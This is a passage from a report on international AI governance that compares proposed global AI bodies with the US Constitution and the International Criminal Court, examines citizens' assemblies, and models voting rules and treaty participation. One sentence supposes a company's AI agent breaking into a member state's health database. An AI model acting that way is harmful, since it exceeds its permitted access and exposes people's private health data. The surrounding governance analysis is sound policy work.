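
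### How the American states escaped the veto

The assembly is modelled on the process that produced the US Constitution. The precedent is a good one in that Americans faced a rule that let one state block reform, and got round it.

Under the Articles of Confederation, in force from 1781, the thirteen states shared a Congress that could not levy taxes. It had to ask the states for money, and they often didn't pay. Amending the Articles required the approval of all thirteen legislatures. In 1781 Congress proposed a 5 per cent duty on imports to pay its war debts. Rhode Island refused in 1782, and Virginia then withdrew its consent. Congress tried again in 1783 with a duty that would last only 25 years and that officials appointed by the states would collect. New York would agree only on terms that Congress found unacceptable, and the plan failed.

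In September 1786, delegates from five states met at Annapolis, at Virginia's invitation, to discuss trade. They called for a larger convention, which met in Philadelphia the following May and sat for almost four months, about twice as long as Guerreschi planned for his assembly. Rhode Island did not send delegates. Each state delegation had one vote, and decisions required a majority of the delegations present. The compromise that gave every state equal votes in the Senate passed by five states to four, with Massachusetts divided.

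The delegates then wrote a new ratification rule under which approval by special conventions in nine states would establish the Constitution, but only among the states that ratified. Congress had asked them to revise the Articles, which would have required the approval of all thirteen states. To avoid a single state's veto, they founded a new union that states could choose to join. Those that refused would stay independent but lose their place in the old union. In *The Framers' Coup* (2016), the legal historian Michael Klarman stresses how far the delegates went beyond what most Americans had expected or wanted.

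Eleven of the thirteen states had ratified the US Constitution when the new government started work in spring 1789. North Carolina joined that November. The Initiative says that all thirteen had approved by 1789, but Rhode Island did not ratify until 29 May 1790, when its convention voted 34 to 32 in favor. Eleven days earlier, the US Senate had passed a bill to cut off trade with the state.

The nine-state rule got the union started, but the prospect of commercial isolation helped bring in the last holdout, Rhode Island, which had less than 2 per cent of the population and was surrounded by states that had joined. Virginia and New York, which were large enough to cripple the union by refusing, ratified only narrowly, by 89 votes to 79 and 30 to 27 respectively.

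### What is missing today

The thirteen states already had a common Congress, common debts and a largely shared language and legal tradition, so the convention was strengthening a loose union that already existed. An AI assembly would have to build the institution and win loyalty to it at the same time.

They had also fought a war together and had reason to fear fighting one another if the union collapsed. David Hendrickson's *Peace Pact* (2003), a history of the founding, treats the Constitution largely as an agreement to prevent such wars. The danger from advanced AI might give governments a similar reason to unite, but they disagree about how serious it is, and the two that matter most see each other as their main rival.

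Above all, the American union could succeed without the consent of any outside power. Britain was far stronger than the new republic, but Congress did not need British permission to collect duties in Boston or Philadelphia. If anything, British pressure helped hold the states together. A ban on dangerous AI is different because one outsider with enough chips can defeat its purpose.

That reverses the pressure that worked on Rhode Island. If thirty medium-sized countries threatened to stop trading AI with the United States, they would face the same problem as states that refused it a certificate under Trager and colleagues' scheme, and they would probably give in first.

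The precedent gives some support to Guerreschi's later strategy. Virginia, the most populous state with about a fifth of the population, called the Annapolis meeting, and its delegates brought the plan that opened the debate in Philadelphia. Virginia led the process but had no veto over the result and lost some important votes. An American-led AI treaty would follow the precedent fully only if the United States also went without a veto and accepted that it could lose important votes.

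Guerreschi also mentions the Swiss federation, a less encouraging example. Its 1848 constitution followed a short civil war and bound even the cantons that had voted against it, and nobody proposes to create an AI authority that way.

### The International Criminal Court

Guerreschi cites the International Criminal Court, which tries individuals for genocide, war crimes and similar offences, as the modern precedent. Trinidad and Tobago revived the idea of such a court at the UN in 1989. The World Federalist Movement, which campaigns for democratic world institutions, convened a coalition of NGOs to support it. The movement's working group on AI now belongs to Guerreschi's coalition.

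In July 1998 a conference in Rome adopted the court's statute by 120 votes to 7, with 21 abstentions. The United States and China voted against it. The statute entered into force in 2002, after the required sixty ratifications. By the time of Guerreschi's keynote, 124 states had joined. So a large majority can create a working institution even when the greatest powers oppose it.

| | US Constitution | International Criminal Court | Guerreschi's assembly |
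|---|---|---|---|
| Who approves the text | A majority of state delegations | 120 states in favour, 7 against | Delegates, with votes weighted mainly by population and GDP |
| Ratifications needed | 9 of 13 | 60 | 65% of participating states |
| Important absentees | Rhode Island and North Carolina, for a time | The US, China, India and Russia | The US and China, unless both join |

The court even has some power over non-members, because it can try their citizens for crimes committed on a member's territory. In 2023 it issued an arrest warrant for Russia's president, Vladimir Putin, over the deportation of children from occupied parts of Ukraine. But the court has no police, and Mongolia, a member of the court, did not arrest Putin when he visited in 2024. The United States also imposed sanctions on court officials in 2020 and again starting in 2025.

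An AI body could copy the territorial rule. If an American company's agent broke into a health database in a member state, the body could investigate and fine the company, or members could close their markets to it. This would help with harms that companies can compensate for and learn from. It would do little to prevent a loss of control over superintelligence, since the penalty would come after the disaster.

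The two institutions also differ in how much a state's absence weakens them. A fair trial for a Congolese warlord is valuable whether or not China is a member of the court, but a cap on training in 124 countries achieves very little if the largest training runs take place in two others. The court therefore shows that small states and NGOs can found an institution without the great powers, but not that such an institution could restrain those powers.

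States sometimes accept collective institutions that limit their freedom of action. *Collective Decision-Making in International Governance* (2014), an article on international law, suggests that one reason is that such institutions guarantee each member a part in future negotiations. For Kenya or Chile, a guaranteed seat in decisions about AI could be worth the risk of losing some votes. The United States and China already have a seat at any AI negotiation that matters, so a federal body would offer them much less for the same risk.

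### Could a global authority become tyrannical?

Some people would oppose a federal AI authority even if every government agreed to join. Immanuel Kant gave the classic argument in *Perpetual Peace* (1795), where he preferred a league of free states to a single world power because he expected a world power to become a despotism. If a world government were bad, people would have no other country to flee to, and there would be no rival states to put pressure on it.

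This worry is greater under Guerreschi's design, because the same organisation would ban dangerous AI everywhere else and run its own leading AI laboratory. If the ban worked, whoever controlled the organisation could control the world's most powerful technology. Guerreschi takes the problem seriously, writing in his 2026 appeal that many people "understandably" think a gamble on superintelligence may be better than a treaty that leads to an authoritarian dystopia.

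Capture is a less dramatic danger but probably a more likely one. Companies would be partners in the laboratory while the safety agency policed them, and the organisation would depend on their expertise. The early members' privileges are supposed to be temporary, but those members could use their extra votes to defend them. Founding bargains can last a long time. To win over states in the Deep South, the American delegates barred Congress from ending the import of enslaved people before 1808.

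The founders could list the authority's powers and leave everything else to its members, but listed powers can be interpreted broadly. The US Constitution lets Congress regulate commerce among the states, and in 1942 the Supreme Court held that this allowed federal limits on wheat that an Ohio farmer grew partly to feed his own animals. A power to ban dangerous AI could expand in the same way, because dangerous models will need fewer chips as algorithms improve, which would give the authority a plausible reason to inspect smaller and smaller computers. A list is also a weak safeguard if the founders intend to add to it. Guerreschi's list already covers digital communications as well as AI, and he hopes to extend the model to nuclear weapons, bioweapons and climate change.

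Courts could strike down decisions that go beyond the list, but if the authority's own members appoint the judges, a majority that wants more power may choose judges who agree. National courts could have the final say instead, as Germany's constitutional court claims to have over the European Union. In 2020 it ruled that the EU's central bank and top court had both exceeded their powers. If American and Chinese courts could overrule a limit on training in the same way, the authority would no longer be federal where it most needed to be.

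A right to leave would also protect members. Britain used one to leave the European Union in 2020, whereas the US Supreme Court ruled in 1869 that no American state could secede on its own. But a government that wanted to build superintelligence could use the same right as one escaping an oppressive authority. A long notice period would give the other members time to respond, but it would also delay the exit of a member with a genuine grievance. Leaving would be easiest for the states that least need protection, because a country with its own chips and laboratories could manage alone, while one that relied on the shared laboratory would lose its access to advanced AI.

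Guerreschi and Savio propose other safeguards, including regular revisions of the charter, citizens' assemblies and digital tools that make decisions more transparent. Guerreschi also wants the authority to use "trustless" systems, which outsiders can check without trusting whoever runs them. These systems could expose secret surveillance or a rigged vote, but they would offer less protection against a majority that abused its powers openly and within the rules.

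The most convincing reply is that states would keep their armies and police. An authority without soldiers could hardly tyrannise a nuclear power, but it also could not force one to stop a training run. Alexander Hamilton saw a similar weakness in the Articles of Confederation. He argued in *Federalist* No. 15 (1787) that Congress failed because it made laws for states, which could ignore them, rather than for individuals. The equivalent for AI would be an authority that licensed and fined companies directly. That might work well in Canada or the Netherlands, where the government would probably let the fine stand, but a company in the United States or China could ask its own government for protection.

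In a large assembly, abuse of power would need the support of many states. Under the newer plan for a treaty led by the United States and China, it would need the agreement of only those two. Each could block misuse aimed at itself, but would have little reason to block misuse that suited them both. A court or a list of powers would offer other countries little protection, because the two governments in charge could ignore it.

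## How would the public take part?

Guerreschi's original plan gave the public a quarter of the seats in his constituent assembly. Those delegates would have formal power because they would vote on a binding charter, although the other three quarters could outvote them. One Project, an American non-profit, wants citizens' assemblies to hold formal power permanently. Altman's "dream scenario" and a plan for a People's AI Constitution Council would instead let the public set rules for AI models. Most of the exercises held so far were only advisory, including the first citizens' assembly with members from the whole world.

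### Drawing a hundred people from the whole world

Civil society groups organised that assembly, the Global Assembly, for COP26, the UN climate conference in Glasgow in 2021. Global Assembly's *The Core Assembly* and *Global Assembly on the Climate and Ecological Crisis*, an evaluation by Curato, Chalaye and colleagues (2023), describe how it worked.

1. Places. A computer picked 100 points on the globe at random, using NASA data on population density, so a crowded district was likelier to come up than an empty one.
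2. Hosts. The organisers found a community organisation near each point, such as a library or a sports club.
3. Candidates. Each host recruited a few local people, ideally by knocking on doors or talking to strangers in the street. This produced a pool of 675.
4. Stratification. A second lottery drew one person for each point, so that the final hundred matched the world's population by gender, age, education and attitude to climate change.
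5. Evidence. Members read a booklet and watched recorded talks by experts and witnesses.
6. Deliberation. They met online for 68 hours over eleven weeks, mostly in groups of four to six with a facilitator.
7. Vote. They approved a declaration by majority.

With 100 members, a country can expect one seat for each per cent of the world's population it has.

| Country | Share of world population | Members in 2021 |
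|---|---|---|
| China | 18.2% | 18 |
| India | 17.8% | 18 |
| United States | 4.3% | 5 |
| Japan | about 1.6% | 0 |
| Singapore | 0.07% | 1 |

The method reliably gives seats to the most populous countries, but not to others. A country of Japan's size has roughly a one in five chance of getting no seat. The Netherlands also got none. These gaps could matter more for AI than for climate, because the chip industry depends on Dutch and Japanese equipment.

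A sample of 100 is also a rough guide to world opinion. If opinion is evenly split, the margin of error at the usual 95 per cent confidence level is

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{100}} \approx 0.098,$$

or about ten percentage points. Suppose that 55 per cent of humanity favours a ban on superintelligence. About 18 out of 100 such assemblies would start without a majority for the ban, purely by bad luck. With 1,000 members, which the organisers hope to reach in future, this would happen less than once in a thousand draws. Members may of course change their minds once they have heard the evidence, which is the point of an assembly.

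The formula also assumes random recruitment, but recruitment in 2021 was only partly random. The rules required at least two degrees of separation between a host and a candidate, but Curato and colleagues found members who were friends or colleagues of their hosts. Covid lockdowns ruled out door-knocking in many places, and one Latin American host thought it too dangerous to approach strangers in the street. Equality by Lot's *The Core Assembly* (2021), a post on a blog about selection by lot, describes the method as a mixture of lottery and co-optation. These departures from random selection favour people with connections to NGOs. Even so, the assembly included people who rarely attend UN conferences. About 70 per cent of the members earned less than ten dollars a day, according to the University of Canberra.

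### What the 2021 assembly achieved

Members presented a draft of their People's Declaration for the Sustainable Future of Planet Earth on the second day of COP26 and revised it afterwards. Among other things, it called on governments to enforce the Paris climate agreement and make ecocide, the mass destruction of nature, a crime. The UN Secretary-General endorsed the assembly, and its organisers spoke at five events in the part of the conference reserved for accredited participants.

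None of this seems to have affected the negotiations. Curato and colleagues found "little evidence" of influence on climate policy. Mellier and Wilson, who helped found the assembly, concede in *A Global Citizens' Assembly on the Climate and Ecological Crisis* (2023) that its impact was probably limited. No government had commissioned the assembly, so none had to reply. The assembly was also asked a very broad question, "How can humanity address the climate and ecological crisis in a fair and effective ...", and it gave broad answers that negotiators could not easily use.

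The members benefited more from it. In a survey, 97 per cent of respondents called the experience very or quite valuable. Some became activists, and one left their job for an environmental NGO. But members grew more pessimistic after watching the conference.

Each member received $600, or $60,000 in total, not counting the cost of hosts, translators and staff. Members were paid the same but took part under different conditions. Some joined from the kitchen table, while others spent the money on equipment or a safe place to connect. One woman in South America travelled twelve kilometres by motorbike to reach her translator, then went back for a night shift in a restaurant kitchen.

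The organisers have since set up a permanent Global Citizens' Assembly, launched in New York in September 2024 with the backing of Brazil, Ireland and Vanuatu, among others. It is better connected to governments than the 2021 assembly was. Iswe Foundation's *COP30 Presidency launches Citizens' Track to bring people's voices into climate decision-making* announced a formal way for citizens to take part in the 2025 climate conference in Belém. The programme for a launch event there, *People in the Lead*, promised an invitation to report back at talks in Bonn and at COP31 in Antalya. The assembly planned to make recommendations on food and climate in 2026. The hosts' invitation gives it an audience but doesn't oblige any state to act.

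### Advice on AI

In 2024 the campaign group Connected by Data explored how a global assembly might deal with AI. Davies sets out several options in *Global Citizen Deliberation on Artificial Intelligence*. Citizens could review the results of AI summits and the scientific reports written for them. Organisers could convene an independent global assembly, or hold local dialogues in many countries and combine the results. They could also use online tools to gather views from far more people, or add AI to the agenda of assemblies on other subjects.

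A review of summits and reports looks the most likely of these to influence governments. Members would respond to a particular document while officials were still discussing it, which would avoid the vagueness of the 2021 question. An independent assembly could ask more fundamental questions, such as whether anyone should build superintelligence, but governments would find its answer easier to ignore.

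Patel and Wilson (2025) wrote in *Could a Global Citizens’ Assembly Rebalance the Nationalist AI Arms Race?* that the permanent assembly planned to start deliberating on AI in early 2026. Its 2026 assembly was about food and climate, but the Global Citizens’ Assembly’s *Where everyone on Earth can take part* lists AI governance among the issues it is meant to cover eventually.

National and regional assemblies have already dealt with AI, on subjects that are manageable for a government that can act on the answers. Belgium convened 60 randomly selected citizens for three weekends in 2024, during its presidency of the European Union, according to Connected by Data's *Options for a Global Citizens Assembly on AI*. In French-speaking Switzerland, 40 people deliberated for four days and made 20 proposals, including a federal AI office. The organisers, the EPFL AI Center, also surveyed 734 residents,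 and the largest share, 31 per cent, named the Swiss government as the main actor for governing AI. In April 2026 the German state of North Rhine-Westphalia opened an assembly on AI and care for the elderly.

The Future of Life Institute held what it calls a "historic gathering", the Pro-Human Assembly, in Washington in 2026, but the name alone does not make it a citizens' assembly. The institute also promotes *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), which demands democratic support for decisions about AI's role in work and society. To show that the public agrees with its principles, the declaration reports a poll of 1,004 likely American voters, more than eight in ten of whom backed human oversight of AI. The poll's margin of error is about three points, so it measures current opinion much better than a hundred-person assembly would. But respondents chose between pairs of opposing statements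 and did not have to weigh the possible drawbacks of oversight.

### Setting the rules for a model

A company can give the public influence over AI without waiting for a treaty. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked about 1,000 Americans to help write a constitution, a list of principles that an AI model learns to follow. The sample roughly matched the country by age, gender, income and region. Participants proposed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes on them. The organisers turned the most widely supported statements into principles, and Anthropic trained one small model on these and another on its own principles.

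*Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024) reported that the public's constitution overlapped with Anthropic's by about half and put more weight on impartiality and accessibility. The models trained on the two constitutions performed about equally well on language and mathematics, but the one trained on the public's showed less social bias. The experiment showed that public input can shape a model without making it worse, but Anthropic decided how much of that input to use. It later added one of the public's principles, on disability rights, to the constitution of its commercial Claude 3 models.

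Other exercises have gone beyond the United States. The Collective Intelligence Project's later Global Dialogues put questions about AI to people in dozens of countries. They take place online, so they miss people without internet access, whom the 2021 assembly's hosts were supposed to reach. vTaiwan's *Recursive Public*, part of a programme that OpenAI funded, found that at least 70 per cent of participants agreed on 307 of 389 statements about the global agenda for AI. When a group of young people discussed how AI should vary between regions and cultures, only 2 of 51 statements reached that level. Agreement about priorities may therefore be a poor guide to whether people would agree on a rule.

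*Earning a Social License for Transformative AI* (Frazier, 2026) proposes using government contracts to give public participation some force. A council of 100 randomly selected Americans would serve for two years, after three months of training. It would choose three constitutions for AI models from candidates submitted by AI companies, research organisations and members of the public who had collected 100,000 signatures. Only companies that trained their models on one of the three could sell them to the federal government.

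The advantage is that Congress would not have to ban anything, and companies that declined would lose only the contracts. But Frazier's council would cover only one country and address how a model behaves, not whether a company should train it. Companies could still be in a dangerous race even if their models followed an excellent constitution in every conversation.

Small councils at least avoid the problem of turnout. In 2012 Facebook asked its users to vote on changes to its policies and promised to accept the result if 30 per cent took part. About 670,000 of its roughly one billion users voted, most of them against the changes. Facebook adopted the changes anyway and abolished the votes.

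### Power inside an institution

One Project's *How to Make AI Serve the Public* goes much further with its Global AI Assembly, or GAIA. Citizens' assemblies would decide which risks are unacceptable and how to share AI's wealth. A technical body would turn their decisions into enforceable standards and answer to the assemblies for the results. GAIA would also hold shares in large AI companies on the public's behalf. Local assemblies would handle matters such as whether a town should allow a data centre.

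Dividing goals from technical work makes sense up to a point, because ordinary people are as entitled as engineers to say how much risk of catastrophe is acceptable. But most decisions involve both goals and technical work. If an assembly asked for a "very low" risk and the technical body translated this into a training cap of $10^{24}$ FLOP, the experts would have made the most important decision. To make that decision itself, the assembly would need to see several possible caps, with the estimated risk and cost of each, and choose between them.

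GAIA would have no police either, so One Project relies on governments to enforce its decisions through chip controls, existing regulation and lawsuits. One Project argues that China need not take part as long as the democracies that control the chip supply cooperate, but this leaves it unclear whether Chinese citizens would have seats. Including them would let people whose government had stayed out help set rules for others, while excluding them would leave out more than a sixth of humanity.

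The United States would have to enforce the rules against its own companies. It could expect about 4 per cent of the seats in a global lottery, compared with 52 per cent of the votes under MacAskill's proposal. One Project compares GAIA to the IAEA, but governments control the IAEA.

### Can a lottery confer authority?

Members of parliament can claim that voters chose them and can remove them, but members of an assembly chosen by lottery cannot. In *Democracy without Shortcuts* (2020), the philosopher Cristina Lafont objects that giving such an assembly power would require everyone else to defer to it blindly. Its members may change their views as they deliberate, so other citizens, who have not heard the same evidence, cannot assume that the members still agree with them.

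Defenders reply that a lottery gives everyone an equal chance to take part, which elections do not. Hélène Landemore makes a wider case for selection by lot in *Open Democracy* (2020). But the equal-chance argument is weaker at global scale. Each person's chance of joining the 2021 assembly was about one in 78 million, compared with about one in 33,000 for Ireland's assembly on abortion, which had 99 ordinary members.

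A better reply is that the existing arrangements have even less consent behind them. Nobody outside a few AI companies agreed to their training plans, and many of the governments that would negotiate a treaty never won a free election. In the foreword to Curato and colleagues' report, the political theorist John Dryzek compares the Global Assembly with UN consultations and with a civil society dominated by NGOs from rich countries. The assembly does well in that comparison. This justifies listening to it, but being better than the alternatives doesn't give it the right to issue orders.

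A treaty could give a citizens' assembly authority, just as legislation gives juries the power to send people to prison. The assembly could also put its proposals to a public vote. Ireland's assembly only advised on abortion, and voters approved the constitutional change in a 2018 referendum. But in 2024 Irish voters heavily rejected two amendments on family and care that had grown out of another assembly's work, though the government had changed some of the wording. The result suggests that the public won't always approve what an assembly does. A global assembly couldn't test its proposals this way, because nobody can hold a free worldwide referendum.

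### An elected alternative

Some campaigners want a UN parliamentary assembly instead. The General Assembly could create one as an advisory body under Article 22 of the UN Charter. This would not require amending the Charter, so the five permanent members of the Security Council could not veto it. National parliaments would send the first members, and direct elections could come later. The European Parliament developed this way. It began in 1952 as an assembly of national parliamentarians with few powers, held its first direct elections in 1979 and gained an equal say over some laws in the 1990s.

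Voters could hold elected members to account, which answers part of Lafont's objection. But elections work only where people can vote freely, and China's members would come from a parliament that the Communist Party controls. A lottery might at least select someone with no official position, such as a farmer from Sichuan, though the farmer might not dare to criticise the government's AI plans. In 2021, hosts in authoritarian countries already found it hard to recruit strangers for a political event about climate change.

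The allocation of seats would also be contentious. India would have about four times as many seats as the United States if they were allocated by population, and about twice as many if they were allocated by the square root of population, a compromise that gives small countries more weight. The European example took decades, so a body that began as advisory in 2027 might gain real powers long after others had made the decisions about superintelligence.

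### Who picks the question and the experts?

In 2021 a Knowledge and Wisdom Committee of nine experts chose the question, the speakers and the content of the booklet. Curato and colleagues compared the committee's discussions with those of the members and found the same gaps in both. The committee focused on what the world could do within five years and set aside the idea that rich economies should stop growing. Critiques of capitalism were then largely missing from the members' discussions too. No one denied climate change in those discussions either, although 32 of the 100 members had said beforehand that they did not consider it a global crisis. Curato chaired one of the assembly's advisory committees, so she had little reason to exaggerate its faults.

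Many members treated the assembly as a school. They called facilitators "teachers" and had few chances to question the experts, most of whom appeared in recordings. One speaker came from a campaign to criminalise ecocide, and the declaration adopted the campaign's demand. The speaker may not have been the cause, but no talk on the list was devoted to the case against criminalisation.

The problem would be worse with AI. Climate assemblies can start from a broad scientific consensus, but AI researchers disagree about whether superintelligence is near and how dangerous it would be. Many of the people who know most about frontier models work for the companies that build them. An assembly that heard mainly from MIRI would probably favour a halt, while one that heard mainly from AI companies might worry more about falling behind China.

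Organisers could reduce this bias by letting opposing camps choose their own witnesses and question each other's. Curato and colleagues recommend making experts available in the small groups and giving citizens a say over the agenda. Members could then replace "How should the world share the benefits of AGI?" with "Should anyone build it?" Translation also needs to improve, because in 2021, 64 per cent of members depended on translators, some of whom reduced long stories to one sentence or added their own opinions.

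### When governments ignore the answer

The recommendations of France's Citizens' Convention for Climate, which met in 2019 and 2020, were not binding, although One Project says they were. President Macron promised to pass on its 149 proposals "without filter", but he rejected three almost at once, and his government weakened many others. The 150 members later gave the government's response an average mark of 3.3 out of 10.

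The founders of the Global Assembly expected to be ignored and hoped that public pressure would achieve what the declaration could not. Mellier and Wilson want assembly members to work with social movements as well as national delegations. Anyone could run a community assembly alongside the main one, which was supposed to widen its reach, but only about 1,300 people took part. A few thousand participants cannot put much pressure on the US or Chinese government.

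A duty to respond would be more dependable. Since 2019, the parliament of Belgium's German-speaking community has had to debate the recommendations of its citizens' assemblies and give reasons for any that it rejects. The founding treaty of an international AI body could include the same duty. If an assembly recommended a lower cap on training under the MIRI draft, the United States and China could still refuse, but they would have to explain publicly why they thought the higher risk was acceptable.

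## What do unanimity and vetoes cost, and what can replace them?

A duty to explain would embarrass a government that blocks a decision, but the decision would still fail. How often that happens depends on how many governments can block. Suppose thirteen states vote on a text, and each accepts it with a probability of 0.9, independently of the others. The chance that all thirteen accept is

$$0.9^{13} \approx 0.25.$$

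If nine are enough, as they were for the US Constitution, the chance is about 99 per cent. Unanimity is harder to reach in larger bodies. If each of the UN's 193 members has a 99 per cent chance of accepting, the chance that they all accept is only about 14 per cent. Each member would have to be 99.6 per cent likely to accept for unanimity to have a 50 per cent chance.

Real governments do not decide independently. Suppose the thirteen states form three blocs of five, four and four, and each bloc votes as one, with a 0.9 chance of accepting a proposal. The proposal then passes 73 per cent of the time under unanimity and only 89 per cent under the nine-state rule, because the bloc of five can block it alone. States therefore gain less from giving up unanimity the more closely they follow their allies.

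The calculation also treats the text as fixed. Negotiators who need every vote usually weaken the text until it passes, so unanimity may produce a weak treaty instead of a failed vote. Which state refuses also matters. Suppose twelve states are nearly certain to accept a cap on training, but the thirteenth, which hosts the leading companies, has a 30 per cent chance of accepting. The nine-state rule will almost certainly produce a treaty, but there is a 70 per cent chance that the country that matters most will have voted against it.

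### Being stuck and being outvoted

The economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock describe the basic trade-off in *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions*, a chapter of their 1962 book *The Calculus of Consent*. The more votes a decision needs, the less often a member suffers from decisions it opposed, but the harder it is to decide anything. The best rule for a member minimizes the sum of the harm from those decisions and the effort of deciding. Here are invented numbers for one member of a body of ten.

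| Votes needed | Expected loss from being outvoted | Cost of reaching decisions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 40 | 5 | 45 |
| 7 | 25 | 8 | 33 |
| 8 | 12 | 14 | 26 |
| 9 | 4 | 30 | 34 |
| 10 | 0 | 90 | 90 |

This member would choose a threshold of eight. Decision costs rise sharply near unanimity because members can hold out for better terms. When six votes are enough, the others can replace a member that asks for too much. When all ten are necessary, every member has a vote the others need, and the most stubborn one gets the best terms. Buchanan and Tullock also count the good bargains that are never made as a decision cost. *The Costs of Decision-Making* notes that dictatorship would be the most efficient rule if only decision costs mattered.

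Suppose another member has twenty times as much to lose from being outvoted. Its total is 110 with a threshold of nine and 90 with unanimity, so it prefers unanimity. If it would lose 100 without an organisation, it will join only under unanimity. Buchanan and Tullock expect people to behave this way when a collective decision could take away their property. Their example is a zoning board that may need the consent of nearly all the neighbours before it changes how someone can use a plot of land.

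A government with a leading AI industry is in much the same position. Buchanan and Tullock assume that members do not know in advance who will be on the losing side, but the United States can guess that many votes in an AI body would be about restricting American companies. Such a government is therefore even less likely to compromise than their theory implies.

### Why states can refuse majority rule

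A majority can only bind states that have joined. In *A Theory of International Cooperation* (1998), the economist Scott Barrett uses a simple game to show why few may do so. There are $N$ identical countries. A country that holds back pays a cost $c$, and its restraint gives every country, including itself, a benefit $b$. Members of the treaty choose together what to do, while outsiders choose for themselves. Because $c$ is larger than $b$, outsiders never hold back. Members hold back if there are enough of them to make it worthwhile, and the stable membership is the smallest $k$ for which

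$$kb \geq c.$$

With $N = 100$, $b = 1$ and $c = 3.5$, four states join. Each gets 4 − 3.5 = 0.5, while each outsider gets 4. If one member left, the other three would each lose 0.5 by continuing to hold back, so they would stop, and the state that left would get nothing. A fifth state would get 1.5 by joining, less than the 4 it gets outside. The hundred states gain 386 in total, compared with 9,650 if they all held back.

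Barrett assumes that members keep their promises, so cheating does not cause the problem here. If all hundred countries joined and threatened to abandon restraint as soon as one left, nobody would believe them, because the other 99 would each lose 95.5 by carrying out the threat. In Barrett's model, treaties attract the most members when they achieve the least. If $c$ rises to 99.5, for example, all hundred countries join, but their total gain is only 50.

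Large agreements survive in several later models described by Karp (2018), for example because governments can commit themselves for a number of years, or because a defection leads to a long and damaging delay before they can agree on anything lasting. Patient governments may also stay if they expect the treaty to collapse when one of them leaves, but Karp warns that the threats this relies on may be implausible.

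### When one defector is enough

The game is different if a single country can cause the disaster. Suppose each of the hundred countries gets 100 if they all hold back and nothing if even one races, and that holding back still takes 3.5 off a country's payoff. A country that expects the other 99 to hold back gets 96.5 by doing the same and 0 by racing, so it no longer gains by free-riding. But if it expects even one other country to race, it loses 3.5 by holding back and gets nothing in return, so it races too. Either every country holds back or none does, as in Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's trust dilemma.

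Eradicating a disease is a similar problem, because a virus that survives in one country can spread again. Barrett shows in *Global Disease Eradication* that coordination is not always enough to achieve it. The last country considers only its own benefit, which is smaller because vaccination elsewhere has already reduced its risk of infection. The benefits of eradicating smallpox were about ninety times the costs, but the World Health Organization approved the initial budget by only two votes. For the first seven years, all donors together gave less than $200,000 a year in cash.

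AI is harder still in one respect, because some governments expect to gain a great deal from racing to develop it, whereas no country made money from smallpox.

Uncertainty about where the danger begins makes this worse. According to *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes* (Barrett, 2013), treaties can easily coordinate countries if the countries know the threshold for catastrophe and the benefits of avoiding it are high relative to the costs. If the threshold is uncertain, coordination normally collapses. *Climate thresholds and heterogeneous regions* (Emmerling, Kornek et al., 2020) confirms that a threshold can hold together a large coalition, even of unequal countries. But nobody knows how much compute it would take to build a superintelligence, and MIRI's researchers call the limits they propose guesses.

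Majority voting does not remove this difficulty. A single country could also afford to cool the planet by geoengineering, whatever the others wanted, and the economist Martin Weitzman proposed that a supermajority decide how much to do. Finus and Furini (2022) object that he does not explain whether countries would agree to such a rule, or what could be done about those that stayed out. The same objection applies to a federal AI body.

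### When unanimity is the best rule available

Members that lose a vote also have to comply, and no world police force can make them. Maggi and Morelli (2006), in *Self-Enforcing Voting in International Organizations*, ask which voting rule works best under these conditions. In their main model, members face a series of decisions about joint action, which succeeds only if everyone takes part. A member that ignores a vote ends cooperation for good. It therefore complies only if

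$$L \leq \frac{\delta}{1-\delta}V,$$

where $L$ is its loss from complying this time, $V$ is the average value of the organisation to it per decision, and $\delta$, between 0 and 1, is how much it values the next decision relative to this one. If $L = 10$ and $V = 2$, then $\delta$ has to be at least 0.83.

When $\delta$ is high enough, the best rule is usually some kind of majority. When it is too low, the best rule is unanimity, which needs no enforcement because nobody has to act against its own interests. In the model, a threshold between the two does not work. If members ignore decisions that pass by seven votes out of ten, raising the threshold to nine will not help, because a state would lose votes less often, but complying with a vote it lost would harm its interests just as much.

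$\delta$ is low if governments are impatient or unstable, or if the organisation rarely makes decisions. It would also be low for a government that expected AGI to give it a permanent lead within a few years, because that government would have little reason to care about later votes.

In their 2003 working paper on the same model, Maggi and Morelli find that an organisation may do best to use unanimity for high-stakes issues and majority voting for technical ones. The European Union does roughly this. An AI body could choose its test methods by majority but require unanimity to change the cap on training. Maggi and Morelli also find that majority voting is easier to sustain when members have similar preferences or can compensate the losers, and that organisations may move from unanimity to majority but never back.

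The model assumes that members are alike and do not know which votes they will lose. Those assumptions are reasonable for thirty countries that import their AI, but not for a body that includes the United States and China.

### Counting the votes differently

Most alternatives to unanimity keep a single organisation and change its voting rule. The simplest is a qualified majority. Under a two-thirds rule, 129 of the UN's 193 members could pass a decision and 65 could block it. But if each state has one vote, those 65 could be the least populous members, which together have about 1 per cent of the world's people.

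A double majority prevents this by requiring a proposal to pass two counts. In the EU's Council, most decisions need the support of 55 per cent of member states, representing 65 per cent of the EU's population. A blocking group must include at least four states, so Germany, France and Italy cannot block a decision alone, even though they have nearly half of the population. But a proposal can fail on either count, and neither count measures the ability to build frontier AI. Adding a third count based on computing power would measure that ability, but it would also restore the United States' veto.

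Commodity organisations began to use weighted voting after the First World War, according to *lit review of some international organisations*, a short research note, and the International Monetary Fund (IMF) and the World Bank adopted it at the end of the Second. Because the IMF's most important decisions need 85 per cent of the votes, the United States can veto them with its share of about 16 per cent.

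The Harnessing AI Risk Initiative would weight votes mainly by population and GDP, but does not specify the proportions. Suppose each counts for half and a decision needs 65 per cent. The weights below use rounded 2025 figures, with GDP at market exchange rates.

| | Share of population | Share of GDP | Voting weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 4.2% | 26% | 15.1% |
| China | 17% | 17% | 17% |
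| India | 17.8% | 3.5% | 10.7% |
| All other countries | 61% | 53.5% | 57.2% |

A blocking group needs more than 35 per cent. The United States and China together have 32.1 per cent, so they cannot block a decision on their own. They easily could with India. With Japan or Germany instead, they would have close to 35 per cent, and whether they could block would depend on rounding.

The result also depends on who joins and how GDP is measured. If India stayed out, the combined American and Chinese share of the votes would rise to about 36 per cent, and the two could block anything they both opposed. If India joined and the drafters adjusted GDP for price differences between countries, the two would have only about 28 per cent. The Initiative also wants the influence of GDP to fall to zero over time. In this example, that would cut the American weight from about 15 per cent to 4, which Washington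 seems unlikely to accept.

### Voting weight and voting power

A member's share of the votes can be a poor guide to its influence. Suppose members A, B and C have 50, 49 and 1 votes, and a decision needs 51. The winning combinations are A with B, A with C, and all three together. A member has power in a winning combination if the others in it would lose without that member.
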